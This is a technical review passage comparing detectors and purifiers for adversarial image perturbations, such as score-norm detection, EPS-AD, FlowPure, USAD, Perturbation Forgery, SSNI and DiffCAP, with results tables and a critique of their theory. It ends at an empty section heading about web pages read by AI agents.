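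| Attack at 4/255 | AUROC | Caught at 5% false alarms | Caught at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, CIFAR-10 | 0.9998 | over 99% | over 99% |
| BIM ℓ2, CIFAR-10 | 0.9674 | 83% | 61% |
| Fast gradient sign, ImageNet | 0.9828 | 91% | 75% |
| PGD, ImageNet | 0.8974 | 56% | 30% |
| BIM, ImageNet | 0.7208 | 21% | 7% |
| BIM ℓ2, ImageNet | 0.6762 | 16% | 5% |

The real distributions may not be bell curves. For example, if a minority of heavily textured photographs have very large norms, the threshold has to be higher to limit false alarms, and the detector catches fewer attacks than the table lists.

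The value of an alarm also depends on how common attacks are. Suppose a service receives 100,000 images, of which 100 are adversarial. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the score norm wrongly flags 4,995 of the 99,900 natural images. For BIM attacks on ImageNet, it catches only 21 of the 100, so about one alarm in 240 is real. At the same 5% rate, even a detector with an AUROC of 0.9998, which would catch practically all 100 attacks, would produce about 50 false alarms for each real one.

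Raising the threshold can fix this if the detector is good. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the detector with an AUROC of 0.9998 would catch about 97 attacks, with 100 false alarms. The one with an AUROC of 0.7208 would catch about one attack. So S-N might be usable on CIFAR-10 but not against BIM on ImageNet, although the CIFAR-10 figure depends on the tails of the bell curves. With 500 natural images, the smallest observable nonzero false-alarm rate is 0.2%.

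### From weak detection to poor stopping

The same overlap is a problem for purifiers that use the norm to decide when an image is clean. ADP's printed algorithm, for example, stops when the norm falls below a fixed threshold. This works only if clean images have norms below the threshold and images with some perturbation left have norms above it.

No single stopping threshold suits both the clear sky and the lawn from the earlier comparison. If the network treats 2 brightness levels of detail in the sky as noise and 12 in the lawn, an attack that adds 4 levels brings the sky to √(2² + 4²), or about 4.5 levels, still far below the untouched lawn. The purifier needs a threshold below 4.5 to clean the attacked sky, but with any threshold below 12 it also removes some of the grass from a lawn that nobody has attacked.

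Deciding when to stop purification is also harder than detecting an attack, because the perturbation shrinks as purification proceeds and a stopping rule has to distinguish a small remainder from none. If a purifier has removed three quarters of a perturbation of 4/255, the remainder is about as strong as a fresh attack of 1/255, which S-N could hardly detect on ImageNet. The comparison isn't exact, since a partly purified image has also lost some texture, but it suggests that the norm is least informative near the point where purification should stop.

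Comparing an image only with itself would avoid the part of the problem that comes from overlap between different images. A purifier could, for example, stop when the norm no longer falls much from one step to the next. But the network removes texture as well as the perturbation, so the norm may keep falling after the perturbation is gone.

Zhang and colleagues did not test any rule for when to stop purifying. They call the timesteps in their plot "purification timesteps", but they kept the images the same and changed only the timestep given to the network. They also used a different score network from ADP's. The argument against using the norm as a stopping rule is therefore inferred from how poorly the norm detects attacks, though the inference is strong for large photographs.

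Despite this criticism, Sun and colleagues in 2025 cited Yoon and colleagues as having established that score norms effectively distinguish adversarial from clean images. Sun and colleagues had themselves found a single norm insufficient. The claim is defensible for CIFAR-10 when the attacker ignores the detector, but the ImageNet results show that it does not hold in general.

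## What do detectors use instead of a single score norm?

Zhang and colleagues replaced the single norm with EPS-AD, a detector that averages an image's scores over many noise levels and compares the result with the averages for natural images. In their tests on ImageNet, it detected nearly every attack with a budget of 4/255, including the BIM attacks that the norm mostly missed. However, they trained part of EPS-AD on adversarial images, which the norm doesn't need, and attacks that use generative models have since evaded it. Other detectors use the norms at several noise levels, the effect of purification, or the statistics of a whole batch of images.

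### The expected perturbation score

The expected perturbation score (EPS) of an image x is the average of its scores at the timesteps from 1 to K:

S(x) = (1/K) · Σₜ s(xₜ, t)

where xₜ is a copy of x noised to timestep t. Zhang and colleagues set K to 20 for CIFAR-10 and 50 for ImageNet, so the noise stays fairly light. EPS-AD then works as follows:

1. Noise the test image to each timestep up to K, pass the copies through a pretrained diffusion model, and average the resulting scores entry by entry. The average has as many entries as the image.
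2. Do the same for a reference set of natural images. The published code uses 500.
3. Compare the test image's EPS with those of the reference set, using the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). A large value marks the image as suspicious.

The MMD depends on a kernel k(a, b), a measure of similarity. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖a − b‖²/2h²), which is 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by the width h. For a single test image y and reference images xᵢ,

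MMD² = average of k(S(xᵢ), S(xⱼ)) − 2 · average of k(S(xᵢ), S(y)) + k(S(y), S(y))

The first term is the same for every test image, and the last is always 1. Only the middle term varies, so EPS-AD effectively ranks images by their average similarity to the reference set.

EPS-AD uses a learned kernel of the form

k(a, b) = [(1 − c) · κ(φ(a), φ(b)) + c] · q(a, b)

Here κ and q are Gaussian kernels, c is a number between 0 and 1, and φ is a convolutional network that extracts features from an EPS. Training adjusts φ, c and the widths of both kernels to maximize the MMD between natural and adversarial images relative to its random variation.

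### The theorem for Gaussian data

Zhang and colleagues support EPS with a theorem. It uses the Gaussian model from the previous section, in which natural images vary equally in every direction. If vₜ is the variance of a noised image in each direction at timestep t, the EPS of a natural image is Gaussian with mean zero and variance

σ_S² = average of 1/vₜ

in each direction. A perturbation δ moves the mean by the average of δ/vₜ and leaves the variance unchanged. The EPSs of two natural images therefore tend to be closer together than those of a natural and an adversarial image.

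The theorem does not show that averaging beats a well-chosen timestep. At one timestep, the perturbation shifts the score by ‖δ‖/√vₜ standard deviations. For the EPS, the theorem's formulas give ‖δ‖ · √(average of 1/vₜ), which always lies between the best and the worst single timestep. Averaging thus protects a defender who doesn't know which timestep to choose, but doesn't strengthen the best signal. (The formula for the variance is somewhat pessimistic, because independent noise partly cancels in an average.)

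The Gaussian assumption also removes any advantage from direction. Suppose the kernel is a plain Gaussian one and the reference set is very large. The average similarity of a test image y to natural images is then proportional to

exp(−‖S(y)‖² / (2(h² + σ_S²)))

which depends only on the length of S(y). In this model, EPS-AD would rank images exactly as the norm of the EPS does. The theorem therefore can't explain why EPS-AD outperforms that norm on photographs. The explanation must lie in what the model leaves out: real scores are not equally variable in every direction, and the learned kernel can pick out patterns that are typical of attacks.

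### Averaging alone and the learned kernel

To separate the effect of averaging from that of the kernel, Zhang and colleagues also tested EPS-N, which uses only the norm of the EPS. The table gives AUROCs on ImageNet for a ResNet-50 classifier and a budget of 4/255. The third column compares EPS-N with the single norm, S-N.

| Attack | EPS-N | Change from S-N | EPS-AD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 0.9987 | +0.016 | 1.0000 |
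| PGD | 0.9978 | +0.100 | 1.0000 |
| BIM | 0.9215 | +0.201 | 1.0000 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.9978 | +0.101 | 1.0000 |
| AutoAttack | 0.9943 | +0.079 | 1.0000 |
| Fast gradient sign, ℓ2 | 0.8191 | −0.064 | 1.0000 |
| BIM, ℓ2 | 0.7172 | +0.041 | 1.0000 |

Averaging helped greatly against most ℓ∞ attacks, most of all against BIM. But it lowered the AUROC for the ℓ2 fast gradient sign attack from 0.8830 to 0.8191 with a ResNet-50, and from 0.767 to 0.702 when Zhang and colleagues used a vision transformer instead.

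A test with different values of K suggests why. With K = 1 on ImageNet, EPS-N had an AUROC of only 0.22 against this attack, so the adversarial images usually had smaller norms than the clean ones. S-N, which adds no noise, was near chance at the same timestep. The adversarial norms may be smaller because, when the network cannot separate noise from texture, it predicts an average of the plausible noise patterns, which has a smaller norm than a typical pattern. A perturbation that looks like texture would then lower the norm for a noised image.

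The AUROC of EPS-N rose to 0.62 at K = 10 and 0.82 at K = 50. But scores are proportionally larger at low noise levels, so a plain average gives the most weight to the earliest timesteps, where the scores rank the images in the wrong order. Multiplying each score by the standard deviation of its noise might improve EPS-N.

EPS-AD was more sensitive to K than Zhang and colleagues suggest. On ImageNet, its AUROC against the ℓ2 fast gradient sign attack was 0.57 at K = 5, 0.69 at K = 10 and 0.99 at K = 20, and it stayed above 0.99 from there up to K = 100. Within this range, a defender can safely set K higher than needed, but setting it too low weakens detection.

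The difference between EPS-N and EPS-AD is largest for very small perturbations. At 1/255 on ImageNet, EPS-N's AUROC ranged from 0.55 to 0.69 across the twelve attacks tested, while EPS-AD's ranged from 0.955 to 0.9997. So the EPS contains a good deal of information about tiny perturbations that is lost when only its norm is used.

### The training data of the kernel

This comparison is uneven. Zhang and colleagues trained the kernel on 10,000 natural images, 10,000 images attacked with the fast gradient sign method and 10,000 attacked with its ℓ2 version, with both attacks at a budget of 1/255. EPS-N and S-N use attacked images only to choose their timesteps. The kernel's training data also included two of the seven attacks in the table, although at a smaller budget.

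EPS-AD therefore differs from EPS-N in two ways: it keeps the direction of the EPS, and it trains its kernel on examples of attacks. Testing EPS-AD with a fixed Gaussian kernel would separate these effects, but Zhang and colleagues report no such test. The training probably accounts for much of the gain, because a plain kernel can do little more than compare lengths.

Training on attacks isn't enough by itself, however. When Zhang and colleagues removed the EPS and compared the raw images, the AUROC on ImageNet fell to about 0.71 for all twelve attacks. The diffusion model evidently extracts information that the kernel can't easily get from the pixels. It suppresses most of the picture's content and leaves fine, noise-like patterns, which should make a perturbation easier to recognise.

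Adding noise to the images helps EPS-AD less than the name "expected perturbation score" suggests. On ImageNet at 1/255, EPS-AD had AUROCs between 0.926 and 0.996 without added noise, and adding noise raised them by about 1.9 points on average and by at most 4.8. Most of the improvement over a single norm must therefore come from the learned kernel and from using many timesteps, which the version without noise also does.

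### Unseen and transferred attacks

A detector trained on one kind of attack may fail on others, so the results on attacks outside the kernel's training set matter most. The detector did only slightly worse on these than on the attacks it was trained on. At 4/255 on ImageNet, its AUROC on unseen attacks was 1.0000. At 1/255, it was 0.998 for the fast gradient sign attack, 0.985 for BIM, 0.964 for PGD and 0.955 for Carlini-Wagner.

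Zhang and colleagues also compared EPS-AD with three older detectors on CIFAR-10, after training the older detectors on the same two attack types. This is a fairer comparison than the one with untrained norms. Against BIM, kernel density estimation, which measures how close an input's features are to those of known images, reached an AUROC of 0.908. Local intrinsic dimensionality, which measures how the distances to neighbouring images grow, reached 0.903, and the Mahalanobis distance, which measures the distance to the average features of a class, reached 0.974. EPS-AD reached 0.9998, but S-N was so close behind at 0.9961 that the results on this dataset are little evidence of the kernel's value.

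On ImageNet, EPS-AD had an AUROC of at least 0.9998 for every attack when the attacker used a ResNet-101 instead of the protected ResNet-50. This is expected, because EPS-AD doesn't use the protected classifier. With a vision transformer as the target, EPS-AD's lowest AUROC was 0.961.

EPS-AD also detected attacks on CIFAR-10 images when it used a diffusion model trained on ImageNet. At 2/255 its AUROC was between 0.966 and 0.999, about as good as with the model trained on CIFAR-10. It therefore probably recognises low-level patterns that look unnatural in almost any photograph. If it measured how improbable an image is among CIFAR-10 photographs, changing the model should have made detection worse.

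### Norms at many noise levels

A detector can also combine noise levels without training on adversarial images. *Multiscale Score Matching for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Mahmood, Oliva and Styner, 2020) did this for the related problem of recognising inputs that don't belong to the kind of data a model was trained on. The method computes the score norm at each of ten noise levels. A second model then learns which combinations of the ten norms are usual for natural training images, and the detector flags inputs with unusual combinations.

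Mahmood and colleagues illustrate the need for several noise levels with a one-dimensional density. Most of the data lie near 10, with a few points around 30 and a small separate cluster at 50. The score is close to zero at both the main cluster and the small one. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 10 only flattens the small cluster. With a standard deviation of 20, the blurred density at 50 slopes up towards the main data, and the score norm there becomes large. But at that level, some points between 10 and 30 have norms similar to those of ordinary data, so the highest level can't replace the others.

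The same problem appeared with images. At the lowest noise level, a score network trained on pictures of clothing (FashionMNIST) gave handwritten digits roughly the same norms as clothing. Using the norms from all ten noise levels separated the two sets better. In another test, with photographs of house numbers as the normal data, the method's AUROC rounded to 1.00 against each of several sets of other photographs.

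Mahmood and colleagues' method has two advantages over EPS-N. It multiplies each norm by the standard deviation of its noise, so that no noise level dominates. Its second model also learns which norms are usual, so it can flag norms that are too small as well as too large, which would help with blank or over-smoothed images.

Multiscale score matching analysis uses score norms at several noise levels instead of one, but it still discards the direction of every score. Mahmood and colleagues did not test it on adversarial images, which differ far less from natural images than pictures of digits do from pictures of clothing. *Localizing Anomalies via Multiscale Score Matching Analysis* (2024) applies the same method to patches of an image. This could help against an attack that changes only a small area, since the change would have less effect on the score norm of the whole image.

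### What purification changes

If a purifier is available, a detector can also compare an image before and after purification. If the purifier denoises in one step, measuring the change in pixel values adds little information beyond the score norm, because the length of that change is proportional to the norm. Purifying over several steps gives a different measure, but natural texture still affects it.

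Comparing the classifier's labels before and after purification avoids some of this problem, because removing a little grass or fur need not change the label. We can roughly estimate how well this would work on CIFAR-10 from results in *FlowPure* (Collaert, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2025). The classifier labelled 95.81% of natural images correctly without purification and 89.99% after DiffPure. DiffPure therefore changed the labels of at least 5.8% of natural images, which a detector based on label changes would wrongly flag. On images attacked with PGD, DiffPure raised accuracy from 0.04% to 89.10%, so the detector would catch at least 89% of them.

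On CIFAR-100, the same calculation gives a false-alarm rate of at least 19%. Repeating the purification and flagging any disagreement would catch more attacks but also raise more false alarms. On CIFAR-10, DiffPure gave the right label in all ten runs for only 73.69% of natural images, so at least 22% would trigger a false alarm. All these figures are for an attacker who doesn't know about the purifier.

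Many detectors use a simpler transformation than purification. According to *VoteAlign* (2026), Feature Squeezing reduces the number of pixel levels and smooths the image, TTP pads it, and Defend-CLIP measures how far an image's features change as the noise level varies. BEYOND, the detector that Collaert and colleagues used for comparison, checks whether slightly altered copies of an image keep the same label and similar features.

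*VoteAlign*, published in November 2026, is designed to raise few false alarms. It puts several detection scores on a common scale and averages them, then raises an alarm only if the average is high and a separate classifier of the image's features also flags the image. Requiring both reduces false alarms but can miss attacks that only one of them would catch. *VoteAlign* also notes that recalibrating a threshold doesn't improve how well the underlying scores separate natural from adversarial images.

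### The initial velocity in FlowPure

FlowPure replaces the diffusion model with a flow, a network that moves an image continuously from one distribution to another. Collaert and colleagues train it on pairs of attacked and clean images. For each pair, the network learns the velocity along the straight line from the attacked image x′ to the clean image x, and that velocity is

x − x′ = −δ

At the start of the path, the network receives only x′ and has to predict the negative of the perturbation. The detection score is the squared length of its output, ‖v(x′, 0)‖², which in effect estimates the squared size of the perturbation.

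This is closely related to the score norm, but FlowPure trains on attacks instead of Gaussian noise. Its training perturbations vary randomly in strength, down to almost nothing, so it learns to leave clean images nearly unchanged. As a purifier, it left the classifier's accuracy on natural CIFAR-10 images at about 96%.

FlowPure detected PGD attacks almost perfectly on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and did better than BEYOND at every strength tested. BEYOND was generally better at detecting Carlini-Wagner attacks, which make smaller changes. FlowPure did better only on CIFAR-100 and at very low false-alarm rates.

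These tests used the same type of attack as in training, and the attacker did not try to evade the detector. Purification results suggest that detection could be less reliable against a different attack. On CIFAR-100, the version trained on PGD restored accuracy under PGD to 52.9%, while the one trained on Carlini-Wagner attacks reached only 28.7%. Collaert and colleagues call their detection results preliminary, which seems right.

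### Testing batches of images

MMD was designed to compare two sets of samples, and some detectors use it to test whether a batch of inputs as a whole differs from clean images. Zhang, Rubinstein and colleagues (2025) combined such a test with a denoiser in *DDAD*, and published the method later that year as *One Stone, Two Birds*, under the name DAD. The method uses the same learned MMD for detection and denoising.

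The kernel compares features from the classifier's second-last layer and is trained on images attacked with the minimum-margin attack, a faster relative of AutoAttack. If the MMD between a batch and a set of clean images is below a threshold, the batch goes straight to the classifier. Otherwise, instead of discarding the batch as a plain detector would, the system adds Gaussian noise to every image and passes the images through a denoiser. The denoiser is trained to reduce both the classification loss and the MMD between its output and clean images.

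Zhang, Rubinstein and colleagues motivate the design with an inequality for two classes:

error rate on attacked images ≤ error rate on clean images + d₁

where d₁, a number from 0 to 2, measures how different the two distributions are. An attacker who keeps d₁ small to avoid detection can't cause many errors. The inequality is correct, but the detector measures the MMD of a finite batch instead of d₁. Natural images fill such a thin part of the space of pixel arrays that even an invisible change can make the distributions hardly overlap, which puts d₁ near 2. A low MMD therefore gives no such guarantee.

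On CIFAR-10, the system had a standard accuracy of 94.2% and a robust accuracy of 67.5% against ℓ∞ attacks of 8/255, compared with 90.2% and 55.8% for Lee and Kim's purifier. On ImageNet, its standard accuracy was 78.6% and its robust accuracy was 53.9%. The robust accuracies may be too high, because the attack as printed is designed to increase the MMD along with the classification loss, while an attacker who wanted to avoid the denoiser would try to reduce the MMD.

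Testing images in batches of 100 creates another weakness. An attacker who slips one adversarial image into a batch of natural ones will probably not change the MMD enough to trigger the denoiser. In tests on mixed batches, accuracy fell from over 90% to about 80% as the share of attacked images approached 30%, because the detector often treated the batch as clean. Average accuracy understates the problem, since a batch with 15% attacked images would still have an accuracy of about 80% if the classifier got every attacked image wrong.

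In *USAD* (June 2026), Zhou, Tian and colleagues address the need for large batches. In their experiments, an MMD test detected 91% of batches of 100 adversarial images, 78% of batches of 50 and 59% of batches of 20. They argue that MMD mainly responds to a shift in the average features, while attacks often change how widely the features spread.

USAD therefore combines two other statistics. Variance discrepancy compares the spread of the features in the two sets. Perturbation-based covariance discrepancy adds Gaussian noise to each image and compares how the features respond, on the grounds that adversarial images often lie near a decision boundary and their features are less stable under noise. Like EPS-AD, USAD adds noise to images, but it measures the response of the classifier instead of a diffusion model. With batches of only 10 images, it detected nearly all adversarial batches at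 4/255, at least 24.8% better than the other batch tests.

USAD also controls false alarms. It pools the clean reference images with the incoming ones, divides them at random many times, and recomputes the statistic for each division. If the threshold is the value that only 5% of the divisions exceed, a batch of clean images from the same source triggers an alarm at most 5% of the time. The guarantee doesn't cover clean images from a different source, such as a new camera, because the test detects any change in the relevant features. An alarm applies to the whole batch, so the operator still has to find which images caused it.

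### Perturbation Forgery and the re-test of EPS-AD

If the learned kernel does much of the work in EPS-AD, one might train an ordinary classifier to recognise perturbations and leave out the diffusion model. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Adversarial Data Using Perturbation Forgery*, did this with artificial perturbations:

1. Attack 1,000 images with the fast gradient sign method and fit a Gaussian distribution to the perturbations.
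2. For each training batch, change the mean and covariance of this distribution at random and draw new perturbations from it.
3. Keep each perturbation only at edges within the parts of the image that stand out or influence the classifier most.
4. Add the result to half of the images in the batch, and train a network to tell the two halves apart.

A theorem is meant to explain why this works on unseen attacks. According to the theorem, the distributions of all perturbations within the same budget are close together, so random variations around one attack can cover the others. But the distribution of harmless noise of the same size is just as close, so closeness alone doesn't show that a detector can separate attacks from everything else. The experiments are much better evidence that the method works on unseen attacks.

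A separate group re-tested EPS-AD using the models its developers had released. On 100 classes of ImageNet at 4/255, EPS-AD had AUROCs from 0.992 to 0.9998 against eight gradient-based attacks. These results are close to the original ones and slightly better than Perturbation Forgery's on six of the eight attacks. The results were very different for attacks that use generative models. Three of those in the table use generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network learns to produce images that fool another, and two use diffusion models. DIRE, a detector of computer-generated images, measures how well a diffusion model reconstructs an image.

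| Attack | Type | EPS-AD | DIRE | Perturbation Forgery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDA | GAN | 0.967 | 0.898 | 0.988 |
| TTP | GAN | 0.700 | 0.910 | 0.968 |
| M3D | GAN | 0.727 | 0.913 | 0.936 |
| Diff-Attack | diffusion | 0.470 | 0.910 | 0.922 |
| Diff-PGD | diffusion | 0.151 | 0.914 | 0.922 |

EPS-AD did no better than chance against Diff-Attack and much worse than chance against Diff-PGD, whose images it ranked as more natural than real photographs 85% of the time. This may be because Diff-PGD's diffusion model removes the fine noise that EPS-AD has learned to detect. Reversing the ranking would give an AUROC of 0.849, so the EPS contains evidence of this attack. A detector that also flagged images that look too natural might catch it, but it would also raise more false alarms.

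Perturbation Forgery detects these attacks because its training images resemble the ones they produce. Generative attacks concentrate their changes around edges and prominent objects, and step 3 imitates this pattern. When Wang, Li and colleagues left out the restriction to edges, the AUROC fell to 0.52 for Diff-Attack and 0.55 for Diff-PGD, but stayed at 0.99 for CDA, whose changes are spread more evenly. An attacker who found another pattern might evade this detector too.

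The supplement to *Detecting Adversarial Data Using Perturbation Forgery* reports that a detector trained on perturbations of 4/255 had an AUROC of about 0.95 against PGD at 2/255, compared with 0.99 after training at both strengths. Another detector, trained on CIFAR-10, did worse than chance on ImageNet, with AUROCs around 0.41, until its developers trained it on both datasets. EPS-AD did better when it used an ImageNet diffusion model on CIFAR-10 images, but the two tests aren't equivalent.

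### Data needs and cost

The detectors differ in whether they need examples of attacks and in whether they can judge a single image.

| Detector | Attacked images in training | Judges | Main cost per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiscale score matching | none | one image | 10 passes through a score network |
| EPS-N | none | one image | 20 or 50 passes through a diffusion model |
| EPS-AD | 20,000 | one image | 20 or 50 passes through a diffusion model |
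| FlowPure | pairs of attacked and clean images | one image | 1 pass through a flow network |
| Perturbation Forgery | 1,000, to fit the noise | one image | 1 pass through a classifier |
| *One Stone, Two Birds* | a full training set | batches of 100 | 1 pass through a classifier, plus denoising if flagged |

EPS-AD took 0.043 seconds per CIFAR-10 image and 2.37 seconds per ImageNet image on an RTX 3090 graphics card. Wang, Li and colleagues measured almost 4 seconds for ImageNet, about eighty times as long as Perturbation Forgery. Shrinking ImageNet photographs to 128 × 128 pixels cut the time to 0.78 seconds, and EPS-AD still reached an AUROC of 0.999 against the ℓ2 fast gradient sign attack. DiffPure takes about 150 denoising steps on ImageNet, so checking an image with EPS-AD takes about a third as many network passes as purifying it. The check saves time only if most images pass it and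 skip purification.

EPS-AD takes more computation than Perturbation Forgery but is only slightly better at detecting gradient-based attacks. Its AUROC on ImageNet was higher by less than 0.01 on average, and it did much worse on generative attacks. At a false-alarm rate of 1% on CIFAR-10, Perturbation Forgery detected between 97.6% and 98.7% of attacked images. Methods that don't train on attacked images would be useful when a defender can't predict the attack, but EPS-N is weak against ℓ2 attacks on ImageNet, and multiscale score matching still needs to be tested on adversarial images.

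## Can the score norm set how much noise each image needs?

A purifier can use the score norm to decide how much noise to add to each image. ADP used it to choose between two noise levels. In 2025, Sun and colleagues made the choice continuous with Sample-specific Score-aware Noise Injection (SSNI). On CIFAR-10, SSNI clearly improved accuracy on clean images but usually made little difference on attacked ones. In a later test with larger, smoother perturbations, a fixed noise level protected far more images than SSNI when both were equally accurate on clean images.

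### From a norm to a noise level

DiffPure adds 100 timesteps of noise to every CIFAR-10 image in the standard ℓ∞ test. Sun and colleagues show that this can be too little or too much. In one example, an attacked image still had a harmful perturbation after 100 timesteps. In another, the classifier mistook a dog for a frog after 100 timesteps but labelled it correctly after 60. Purification is random, so single examples like these may partly reflect chance.

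They then attacked a batch of CIFAR-10 images with budgets from 0 to 8/255 and found that the score norms rose with the budget. The norm therefore carries some information about the strength of a perturbation. However, this test compares the same images at different budgets, which is impossible during purification because only one version of each image is available.

SSNI uses the norm of the EPS, the average of an image's scores over many light noise levels, here up to timestep 20. It compares this norm, n, with the EPS norms of 5,000 clean images. The linear rule sets the noise level to

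t(x) = t* · (n − n_min) / (n_max − n_min) + b

where t* is the purifier's usual noise level, and n_min and n_max are the smallest and largest norms among the clean images and the input itself. The sigmoid rule is

t(x) = (t* + b) / (1 + exp(−(n − μ)/τ))

where μ is the mean norm of the clean images. Here τ is a temperature, not a threshold, and controls how abruptly the noise increases around μ. Sun and colleagues set it to 20, which gave the best robust accuracy. The constant b, called the bias, allows the noise to exceed t*.

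To see how the rules differ, suppose the clean images have norms from 100 to 300 with a mean of 180 (invented values), t* is 100 and b is 0.

| EPS norm of the input | Timesteps, linear rule | Timesteps, sigmoid rule |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 20 | 12 |
| 180 | 40 | 50 |
| 220 | 60 | 88 |
| 260 | 80 | 98 |

The sigmoid rule gives an average clean image half the usual noise, and the amount quickly approaches the full level as the score norm rises above the mean. The linear rule gives the full amount only to images whose norm matches or exceeds the largest clean norm. A single heavily textured photograph among the 5,000 clean images could therefore raise that maximum and reduce the noise for almost every attacked image.

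This may explain why the linear rule did worse. With the EPS norm, the rule lowered robust accuracy under ℓ∞ PGD with EOT for all three purifiers tested, with both classifiers. DiffPure's robust accuracy, for example, fell from 47.98% to 46.35%. The main results below therefore use the sigmoid rule.

Both rules change only the amount of Gaussian noise. *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification* (2026) instead trains a network to produce the noise itself, for systems that recognise people by their voices.

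### Results on clean and attacked images

Sun and colleagues added SSNI to DiffPure, to GDMP without its guidance, and to Lee and Kim's purifier. The attack was PGD with EOT, using a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. The table gives accuracies without and with SSNI for a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. The ± values are standard deviations over three runs.

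| Dataset and purifier | Standard accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, DiffPure | 89.71 → 93.29 | 47.98 ± 0.64 → 48.63 ± 0.56 |
| CIFAR-10, GDMP | 92.45 → 94.08 | 36.72 ± 1.05 → 40.95 ± 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10, Lee and Kim | 90.10 → 93.55 | 56.05 ± 1.11 → 56.45 ± 0.28 |
| ImageNet, DiffPure | 68.23 → 70.25 | 30.34 ± 0.72 → 33.66 ± 1.04 |
| ImageNet, GDMP | 74.22 → 75.07 | 0.39 ± 0.03 → 5.21 ± 0.24 |
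| ImageNet, Lee and Kim | 70.18 → 72.69 | 42.45 ± 0.92 → 43.48 ± 0.25 |

For DiffPure on CIFAR-10, most of SSNI's benefit is on clean images. Each test used the same 512 images, so the gain of 3.58 points in standard accuracy is about 18 images, and the gain of 0.65 points in robust accuracy is about three. If the runs are independent, the robust gain is about 1.3 times its standard error, so it could easily be chance. The gain for Lee and Kim's purifier on CIFAR-10 is even smaller. SSNI is still useful because it improved accuracy on clean images without a measurable loss of robustness.

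The robust gains for GDMP, and for DiffPure on ImageNet, are too large to attribute to variation between runs, but they may not come from matching the noise to the image. GDMP used only 45 timesteps on ImageNet, which gave it almost no protection, and SSNI's bias, b, can raise the noise above that level. In a separate test on CIFAR-10, increasing b from 0 to 30 raised robust accuracy from 55.3% to 59.2% and lowered standard accuracy from 94.3% to 93.0%. On ImageNet, increasing b from 0 to 50 raised robust accuracy from 39.3% to 43.9%. Adding the same constant for every image therefore raised robust accuracy by about as much as the largest gains in the table.

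Results under other attacks were similarly mixed. On CIFAR-10, SSNI raised DiffPure's robust accuracy by 0.21 points under AutoAttack and 1.15 under Diff-PGD, but lowered it by 0.06 under ℓ2 PGD with EOT. Under BPDA with EOT, it lowered the robust accuracy of Lee and Kim's purifier by 1.10 points.

The PGD attack accounts for SSNI by recalculating each image's noise level at every step, but its objective is only the classification loss, with no term for lowering the EPS norm. An attacker who also tried to lower the norm could make SSNI add less noise, so these results may overstate SSNI's robustness.

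Sun and colleagues compared SSNI with each purifier's usual noise level. A lower fixed level would also raise standard accuracy, as Nie and colleagues found for DiffPure. Testing whether the norm helps would require comparing SSNI with a fixed level that gives the same standard accuracy.

SSNI takes longer because it computes the scores before purification starts. It added about half a second to DiffPure's 3.9 seconds on CIFAR-10, and 5.5 seconds to DiffPure's 9.0 seconds on ImageNet.

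### A single norm in place of the EPS norm

Sun and colleagues also tried SSNI with an ordinary score norm at one noise level, using the sigmoid rule. The table shows standard and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the same PGD attack.

| Purifier | Fixed noise | Single norm | EPS norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 89.71% / 47.98% | 92.84% / 47.20% | 93.29% / 48.63% |
| GDMP | 92.45% / 36.72% | 93.42% / 34.24% | 94.08% / 40.95% |
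| Lee and Kim | 90.10% / 56.05% | 93.55% / 55.47% | 93.55% / 56.45% |

With the single norm, standard accuracy rose and robust accuracy fell for all three purifiers. That is the expected result if using the norm spared most clean images from excess noise but left some attacked images with too little.

The ablation gives only limited support to Zhang and colleagues' verdict that a single norm is weak. The drops for DiffPure and for Lee and Kim's purifier are smaller than the standard deviations of the single-norm results, which are 1.22 and 1.15 points. With the linear rule, the single norm gave higher robust accuracy than the EPS norm for both purifiers (46.92% against 46.35% for DiffPure, and 54.52% against 53.71% for Lee and Kim's). The advantage of the EPS norm therefore depends on the rule that turns it into a noise level.

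These results are also consistent with the nearly perfect detection of attacks on CIFAR-10 with a single norm, where the norm only had to rank attacked images above clean ones. In SSNI, the norm must indicate how much noise each image needs while the whole purifier is under attack.

### DiffCAP and successive embeddings

Fu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-based Cumulative Adversarial Purification for Vision Language Models*, chose the noise level without using the score. Their method, DiffCAP, protects vision-language models, which take images and text as input and answer in text. These models first turn an image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that represents its content. DiffCAP adds noise until the embedding stops changing much:

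1. Add 10 more timesteps of noise.
2. Compute the embedding of the noised image.
3. Compare it with the previous embedding. If their cosine similarity is below 0.96, return to step 1. Otherwise, stop adding noise and run the reverse process.

The cosine similarity is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. The idea is that a small amount of noise disrupts an adversarial perturbation and so changes the embedding sharply. Once the perturbation has lost its effect, more noise should change the embedding less.

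Fu and colleagues set the threshold of 0.96 using 100 pairs of clean and attacked images. They added noise to both until the similarities for the two groups were statistically indistinguishable, then used the clean images' mean similarity as the threshold. DiffCAP therefore needs examples of attacks, though far fewer than EPS-AD.

In a test with OpenFlamingo, a vision-language model with 9 billion parameters, an attack of 4/255 reduced the quality score of its captions from 79.7 to 1.1. DiffPure restored the score to 72.3 and DiffCAP to 78.4. On clean images, the scores were 74.9 with DiffPure and 81.4 with DiffCAP. DiffCAP was also faster, taking 1.1 seconds per image compared with 2.3 for DiffPure. Lighter noise helped particularly when the model had to read text in a picture. On clean images, DiffPure reduced the accuracy of another model, LLaVA, at this task from 37.1% to 20.9%, while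 DiffCAP reduced it only to 28.3%.

The theory behind DiffCAP explains little of this. One theorem states that enough noise restores the correct label if the label would survive the same noise on the clean image. But DiffCAP generally stops well before 75 timesteps, while the theorem's formula requires about 560 for a full perturbation of 2/255 on a 224 × 224-pixel image and a classifier that is right 90% of the time under noise.

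A second theorem puts an upper limit on how much the embedding changes at each step. This limit falls as noise accumulates, for clean and attacked images alike, so a stable embedding doesn't prove that the perturbation has lost its effect. A perturbation that survives light noise could keep the embedding stable from the start and make DiffCAP stop too early.

### Web pages read by AI agents

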